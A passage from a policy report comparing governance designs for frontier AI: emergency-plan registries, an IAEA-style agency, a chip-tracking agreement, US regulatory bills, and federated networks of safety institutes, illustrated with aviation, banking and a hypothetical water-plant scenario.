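Each plan in this case looks reasonable by itself, and only comparing them shows that nobody would act first. Mengesha therefore wants parties to disclose how they would reach a decision as well as the event that would trigger it. The scenarios could be shared widely, and the plans only with the authority and the parties that need them.

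Parties with good plans might get lighter regulation, public computing power or access to government contracts. They might also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. A first version would need only some scenarios, a few willing parties, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises.

### Vague plans, empty promises and paperwork

A company that promises only to "take appropriate action" in its plan keeps its bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A precise plan could reveal to a rival when the company would stop work, or to an attacker how much it would tolerate before reacting. Limiting access to the plan reduces both risks, but the authority could still use it against the company that filed it. Companies would be more willing to be specific if they had protection like Australia's limited use rules. The authority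 could also require a trigger, a first action and a deadline, and leave later steps open, since no plan will fit every emergency.

Empty promises are harder to prevent. Mengesha suggests that openness without legal commitments might improve coordination considerably. The experiments only partly support this, because early signals helped some groups, but most players facing a wide range of thresholds broke pledges that everyone could see. Drills would test whether a company has the staff and authority to carry out its plan, but not whether it would shut down a profitable product in a real emergency.

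A bond helps only if it is large enough. If stopping a model would cost a developer $500 million, the threat of losing a $50 million bond will not change its decision. Someone must also decide whether the trigger has been met, often from evidence that only the developer holds. A large bond could discourage a developer from looking for that evidence, or lead it to choose a trigger it never expects to reach.

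Filing plans would burden some parties more than others. If ten parties each filed plans for twenty scenarios, there would be 200 plans, and many would need revision whenever a developer released a much more capable model. A large developer could hire people for this, but a hospital network might give it to someone who already runs its computer security, and many governments would rely on the same few officials who attend the overlapping international forums. Frequent drills on two or three scenarios would probably achieve more than many plans that nobody has rehearsed.

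Private rewards could attract parties that are not moved by appeals to the common good. In the example of the five developers, suppose those that pay also receive something worth 1 that the others do not, such as access to a government contract. The net cost of paying falls from 2 to 1, so the chance of being pivotal needs to exceed only one sixth. Paying then becomes worthwhile at all three levels of trust, even if nobody knows whether three, four or five contributors are needed. However, the registry's rewards would have to depend on performance in drills, or companies would have reason to file impressive plans and prepare no further.

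## Proposals for a central body and for linked separate bodies

Mengesha's registry needs an authority to collect and compare emergency plans, and no international body has that job. Some proposals would create a central body with its own inspectors or the power to stop a model. Others would leave power with national offices and connect them better. Either way, somebody has to decide who joins, who pays, who may examine the models and what happens to a party that refuses.

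### An agency, a chip agreement and a joint project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described three international institutions that could grow out of national regulation. All three depend on frontier models requiring huge numbers of advanced chips to train. Many steps in the supply chain for those chips have only one to three suppliers in the world. By comparison, each dual-use item on the nuclear exporters' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

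An International AI Agency would resemble the IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. It would help its members do research and share the benefits of AI, and it would check that their regulators met common safeguards. Belfield wanted it to develop in stages. The AI safety institutes would test frontier models and build up their network, governments would agree on safeguards at the AI summits, and the agency would then monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. Inspectors might not need to see what a data centre is working on. In one method Belfield described, national auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run.

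The second institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give the agency a means of enforcement. A country could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified its regulatory system. Every chip would have a unique number in a registry, auditors would make random checks on the chips' locations, and manufacturers might later add security features to the chips. The agreement is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology.

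Belfield's third institution would build AI as well as control it. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at a few heavily guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it worked, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argued that such a partnership could be safer, more legitimate and less adversarial than projects run by large technology companies or single states. The claim that it could be less adversarial is the hardest to accept, because China would see its main rival and that rival's allies combine their resources and seek an agreement with it only at the end.

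Allies would also have reason to be careful. British scientists helped build the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. The American government's withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 also affected users in allied countries. A country that helped pay for a joint project would want a legal right to use the results, even if the American government objected.

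Belfield acknowledged that all these designs would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers could spread training across many sites. Developers now get considerably more from the same computing power than they did in 2024, so counting chips is now a weaker way to control risk. China also makes some AI chips of its own, which would limit the effect of an import ban. Belfield expected the institutions to take years or decades to build.

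### Three American bills for a national regulator

A national legislature can create a regulator without waiting for a treaty. Many of the leading developers are American, so an American regulator's decisions would affect users in most other countries. Members of Congress put forward three proposals for one in late 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

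| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer must do | Meet federal safety standards | Get approval before releasing a model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
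| Status on 4 December 2026 | Discussion draft | Introduced on 3 December | Revision of a bill introduced in July |

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the draft, CAISI could limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities or the resources it puts into developing them. This would turn much of Amodei's pacing proposal into law. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three, but point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

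Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act as part of what his office, in a release carried by Targeted News Service, called a major AI safety package. The act would require developers to get a licence for each advanced model, so a model would stay off the market unless the government granted one. Under the other two bills, the government would have to act to keep a model off the market.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the most detail about how a regulator would work. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the strictest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would hire a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The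 secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, or 90 days under a final one, and could renew a final order only with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed such risks. The definition did not specify whose benefits counted. A country where few people use a model could face much of the risk from a cyberattack and receive little of the model's benefit.

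The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it, so if better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the law might not cover it. Trahan published a summary of her revised version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so these details may have changed. One known change is that states could keep stronger laws of their own.

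A regulator also needs enough staff to use its powers. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the July text used only a single line of its definitions to create the new official who would run the system. It gave that official 180 days to write the main rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a framework that let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline for testing it. Under that framework, an understaffed office would approve models by default whenever it fell behind. The institute also notes that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because they would have only about five frontier developers to cover. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, suggests that the government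 test first and gradually hand the work to approved private firms if a healthy market develops.

Other proposals give other bodies the power to stop a model. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This power is narrower than that of the agency Amodei has said he prefers, which could block releases. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The July version of FRONTIER, however, made the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both, it would have to decide which department had final authority.

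None of these bills is close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers have not agreed on the core ideas and that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and they would need many more Republicans to override a veto. Centralising responsibility is difficult even inside Congress. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

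### Ways to link the bodies that already exist

In the simplest federated design, each AI safety institute stays under its own government, does the work it is best at and shares the results with the others. For example, Britain might concentrate on cyberattacks and Singapore on AI agents. The institutes' existing network already works partly like this, though a few members run most of the joint tests.

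Mutual recognition would save other countries from repeating those tests. Chemical regulators have worked this way since 1981, when OECD members agreed to accept one another's safety data. A laboratory that tests a pesticide in Japan must follow agreed methods and let Japanese officials inspect its work. Regulators in Canada then have to accept the data, but they still decide whether to allow the pesticide. Several countries outside the OECD, including India and South Africa, have joined the system.

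AI testers could copy this division between facts and decisions. If one institute found that a model could break into a certain kind of network, all governments would accept the finding, and each would choose its own response. Unlike a chemical, however, a model can change after the test, because its developer can update it every few weeks or give it new tools. Recognition would therefore have to apply to a particular version with particular safeguards, and expire when either changed.

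The parties would also have to agree on what they were testing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that countries and American states disagree on key definitions and scope, details that have often held up legislation. For example, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, one-tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER bill. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face extra duties in Europe but none under the bill.

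A common roadmap would connect a wider range of initiatives. The World Internet Conference proposed linking separate efforts through five shared mechanisms for evaluating models, checking whether parties keep their commitments, reporting incidents, setting rules for agents and open models, and helping countries with less capacity. It wanted to connect these mechanisms so that a finding in one country could improve protection in another. The overlapping forums have already agreed on most of the subjects, so a useful roadmap would have to name who does each task and by when.

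A small secretariat could keep track of those tasks. Suppose the members want a test for AI agents that attack hospitals. The secretariat asks which institutes have the right staff, proposes that one institute lead the work and two others check it, and records who accepts. It cannot order an institute to take on a task, but it can publish a list of tasks that nobody has taken. Twenty staff at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, half of CAISI's budget. The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a small coordinating office in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, and decided not to recommend an international agency at that stage.

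The table compares the designs. Where a proposal leaves the funding open, it gives the most likely source.

| Design | Members | Powers | Funding | Access to models | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | States that accept its safeguards | Certify national regulators; inspect | Dues from states | Through members' laws | Withdraws certification |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States that make or import chips | Track and audit chips | States and chip makers | Not needed | Ban on chip imports |
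| Allied partnership | United States, its allies and companies | Train frontier models | Governments and companies | Full, as the developer | Control of the sites |
| National regulator | One country, plus foreign firms that sell there | Test, license or suspend models | Taxes or fees | Legal right | Fines and orders |
| Network of institutes | Countries with a testing office | Run joint tests; give advice | Each pays for itself | Developers' consent or national law | None |
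| Mutual recognition | Countries that trust one another's tests | Accept or reject results | Each pays for itself | Whatever the testing country has | Ends recognition |
| Roadmap and secretariat | Governments, companies and standards bodies | Propose and track tasks | Small dues | None | Publicity |

### The case for one body, and the nuclear precedent

A central agency would give everyone one place to send warnings. An agency with a duty desk could have passed OpenAI's warning about the Medicare intrusion to the right Australian officials the same day. Developers would also have one set of rules to follow and one form for reporting an emergency.

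Pooling expertise would help smaller countries most. Few governments can afford a team that tests frontier models, but many could help pay for a shared one. A central body could also give them a vote. A country without a testing office has no seat in the institutes' network, while the IAEA admits countries with no nuclear industry and helps them use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. An AI agency could similarly offer training and computing power, which would provide some of the capacity that governments asked for in Geneva.

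The main objection is that the great powers would refuse to join. The United States has already rejected centralised international control of AI, and without American cooperation an agency would have no legal access to most of the leading developers. Washington and Moscow both supported the IAEA, the nuclear precedent, but the NPT later made inspections compulsory only for countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers chose their own terms for inspections. The great powers accepted the system partly because it mainly restricted others. An AI agency on those terms would inspect countries with few frontier developers and leave out the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

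Supporters of an agency can reply that it does not need every great power at the start. Frontier developers want customers abroad, and a group of governments with large markets could ban models that the agency had not examined. The group would need to include the EU and probably Japan, Britain and India. An American developer might then agree to inspections even if the US government had not joined the agency. The threat of a ban would be less convincing if businesses in these markets already depended on American models, because a ban would hurt them too.

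Inspection has a mixed record even where countries have accepted it. While the IAEA was checking Iraq's declared nuclear material before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited. In 1997 the agency's board approved a new type of agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following month and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

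Even so, nuclear inspectors have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack, because they can weigh what they are looking for. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and plans its inspections to notice if that much goes missing. No comparable amount of computing power separates a safe model from a dangerous one. A thief can also copy a model and leave the original in place, so finding it there does not show that nothing was taken.

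A single body would also be the obvious target for companies that wanted to influence the rules. Its staff would need technical experience available mainly at frontier developers, and many would expect to return there. Governments can reduce this danger by keeping developers from choosing or paying their own testers. The SAFE AI Act would do this by using government evaluators. The July FRONTIER bill relied on verifiers that developers hired, but the verifiers would have had to prove their independence from the industry to get a licence, and Congress's auditors would have reported on that independence every year.

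Fees can also go to the regulator instead of the verifier. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework from Representative Jayapal in which companies would pay for federal charters, and the fees would fund a national authority that oversaw testing. The framework is based on the supervision of American national banks. Fees protect a regulator from budget cuts, but they also give it a reason to avoid losing its largest payers, since there are only about five frontier developers and the loss of one could greatly reduce its income.

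### The case for linked bodies, and lessons from aviation and banking

Linked bodies can begin work sooner because they don't need a treaty. The institutes' network wrote its first guide within months, whereas the IAEA opened almost four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and the NPT came into force 13 years after that. National bodies also answer to voters, so Australians are more likely to accept an order to switch off a hospital's AI system if it comes from a regulator their parliament created. Local staff can notice failures that a distant agency would miss, as speakers of Telugu and Kiswahili did when they corrected automated grading.

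A network can also keep working without one of its members, as the institutes did when they tested AI agents without the United States. If one agency had done all the testing with American money, the work might have stopped.

Aviation shows the value of several authorities that can act alone. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries recognise one another's aircraft certificates if these meet minimum international standards. Other authorities largely relied on the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Dozens of countries followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March. Europe's regulator made its own assessment and let the aircraft fly again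 about ten weeks after the FAA did.

The same case therefore counts against mutual recognition and for a federation. Foreign authorities accepted the 737 MAX's certificate without examining it closely enough, but they kept the power to ground the plane themselves. If a single world regulator had certified the plane and been the only body able to ground it, passengers would have depended on that regulator to admit its own mistake. For AI, this is a reason to let several institutes repeat at least some tests, even when they trust one another.

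Civil aviation also compensates for its central body's weak enforcement powers, because a national regulator can limit access to a valuable market. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes standards for 193 countries and audits how well they supervise safety, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessments, and if it finds that a country's supervision falls short, that country's airlines cannot start new services to the United States.

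The comparison with AI fails in at least two ways. Officials can ground an aircraft because it has to land somewhere, but people in a country that has banned an AI model can still reach it. Aviation authorities also learn from crashes that are visible and well recorded, whereas an AI incident can go unnoticed, as the Medicare intrusion did.

The usual complaint about federations is that members agree to rules and then don't comply, and bank supervisors have this problem. The Basel Committee, which central banks set up in 1974 after a German bank failed, has a small secretariat and no legal power. Its members write common rules and then put them into national law. The United States, Britain and the EU all missed the January 2023 date for its latest set of capital rules. Each was watching whether the others would go first, since strict rules could put its own banks at a disadvantage. AI regulators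 would face the same temptation to wait for others to act.

Dividing supervision between countries can also hide problems. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International operated in about 70 countries, with its main businesses split between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. No supervisor had a complete view of it, and the bank concealed enormous losses and fraud until authorities closed it in July 1991. The following year, the Basel Committee agreed that each international bank should have one home authority that supervises it as a whole. A host country that thinks the home authority is not capable of doing so can restrict the bank or refuse it entry.

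The home supervisor of a large bank now convenes a "college" of supervisors from the main host countries to share information and plan for a crisis. This may be the most useful financial model for AI, because one authority is responsible for the whole company while the others keep their powers. The analogy fails in a fast crisis. Supervisors can put pressure on a bank at any time because it needs central banks and payment systems every day, and they can measure its losses in money. A developer that has already published a model's weights no longer depends on anyone's permission, and regulators have no common unit for measuring the danger.

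Supervisory colleges can also exclude small countries. A bank's home supervisor may not invite the supervisor of a country where the bank does little of its business, even if the bank dominates that country's market. A federation for AI would have a similar weakness. Most countries that use frontier models have no AI safety institute, and recognising other countries' tests would save them money without giving them a say in how those tests are run. A secretariat could reserve places for them in joint tests, or neighbouring countries could share an institute. Either option would cost much less than a global agency, but the wealthier members would probably have to pay for it.

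The two approaches partly overlap. Belfield's agency would grow out of the institutes' network. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan of October 2026 combines strong federal standards with common standards among allies and a secure channel to China, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The EU partly centralised its banking supervision in 2014, when the European Central Bank took direct charge of supervising the largest banks in the euro area and left most of the others to national authorities. That worked because the countries already shared a currency, a body of law and a court to settle their disputes, none of which the countries with frontier developers share.

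### One dangerous model in forty countries

In a hypothetical case, a developer finds that one of its models can take control of equipment in water-treatment plants. Businesses in forty other countries already use the model. The developer runs it on its own computers and has not published the weights. In this case, each design in the table has been fully set up, and the developer's government belongs to it.

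| Question | Central agency | Linked bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Who is told? | The developer tells the agency, which alerts every member | The developer tells its home institute, and the secretariat alerts forty contact points |
| Who may test? | The agency's staff, with full access | The home institute, with full access; others test the public version or accept its results |
| Who can order action? | The agency's director, within limits set by treaty | Each government at home; the developer's own government can stop it everywhere |
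| Who settles disagreement? | The agency's board, then a tribunal | A third institute repeats the test; each government makes its own decision |

With a central agency, the developer sends one report, and the agency's testers confirm the danger that evening. The director suspends the model for two weeks, and all forty governments have the same instructions by morning. The process is this quick if the treaty lets the director act before consulting the board. Governments may not agree to that, because a mistaken order could shut down businesses in every member country. If the board has to vote first, the developer's government could delay the order by asking for more evidence.

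With linked bodies, the home institute tests the model with the developer's help while two others try to reproduce the result through ordinary access. The secretariat sends the same warning to everyone. By the next day, some countries have told businesses to stop using the model, others have restricted it only in water plants, and a few have done nothing because their contacts were away. The developer may switch the capability off worldwide because that would be easier than handling forty different instructions.

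Which design is better depends partly on how many gaps an attacker needs. Suppose each of the forty governments has a 95 per cent chance of acting within a day, independently of the others, while a central agency has a 90 per cent chance of acting for all of them.

| Outcome after one day | Central agency | Linked bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of countries protected | 36 | 38 |
| Chance that all forty are protected | 90% | 13% |
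| Chance that none is protected | 10% | Almost zero |

The figure of 13 per cent is 0.95 multiplied by itself forty times. If each country's risk depends only on its own precautions, the linked bodies do slightly better and avoid a total failure. If an attacker can use the model through any one unprotected country to reach water plants in all the others, the central agency does far better. In practice the governments would not act independently, as the calculation assumes, because they would all be waiting for the same warning. Neither design would help while the developer stayed silent, as OpenAI did at first.

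A strong regulator in the developer's country could close all the gaps at once. If the developer were American and the July FRONTIER bill were law, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model's deployment, including to customers abroad. The forty governments would have no part in the decision. According to the bill's official summary, federal officials would receive reports, as would state attorneys general who request them, and the developer would get a hearing, but the summary doesn't mention foreign governments. If the secretary decided that the benefits outweighed the risk, the forty governments could still block the model in their own countries, but only if they had been told about the risk. Adding a college of the countries that use the model most would deal with this with relatively little effort.

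Disagreement would be hardest to settle when everyone accepts the test results, because repeating the test would not help. Suppose the institutes agree that the model can take over one in five types of water plant. A country with none of those plants wants to keep using the model, and its neighbour, which has hundreds, wants it switched off. An agency could impose an answer by majority vote, but the losing side might leave, as North Korea left the NPT. Linked bodies would let each country decide for itself, so the neighbour's plants would remain exposed to anyone using the model across the border. The neighbour would have to ask the developer or the developer's government to block certain requests everywhere.

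Neither design can stop the model if the developer has already published the weights. Either would then help most by telling the water companies what to repair. A central agency might reach the forty governments sooner, but local officials would know which plants had the vulnerable equipment and whom to call.
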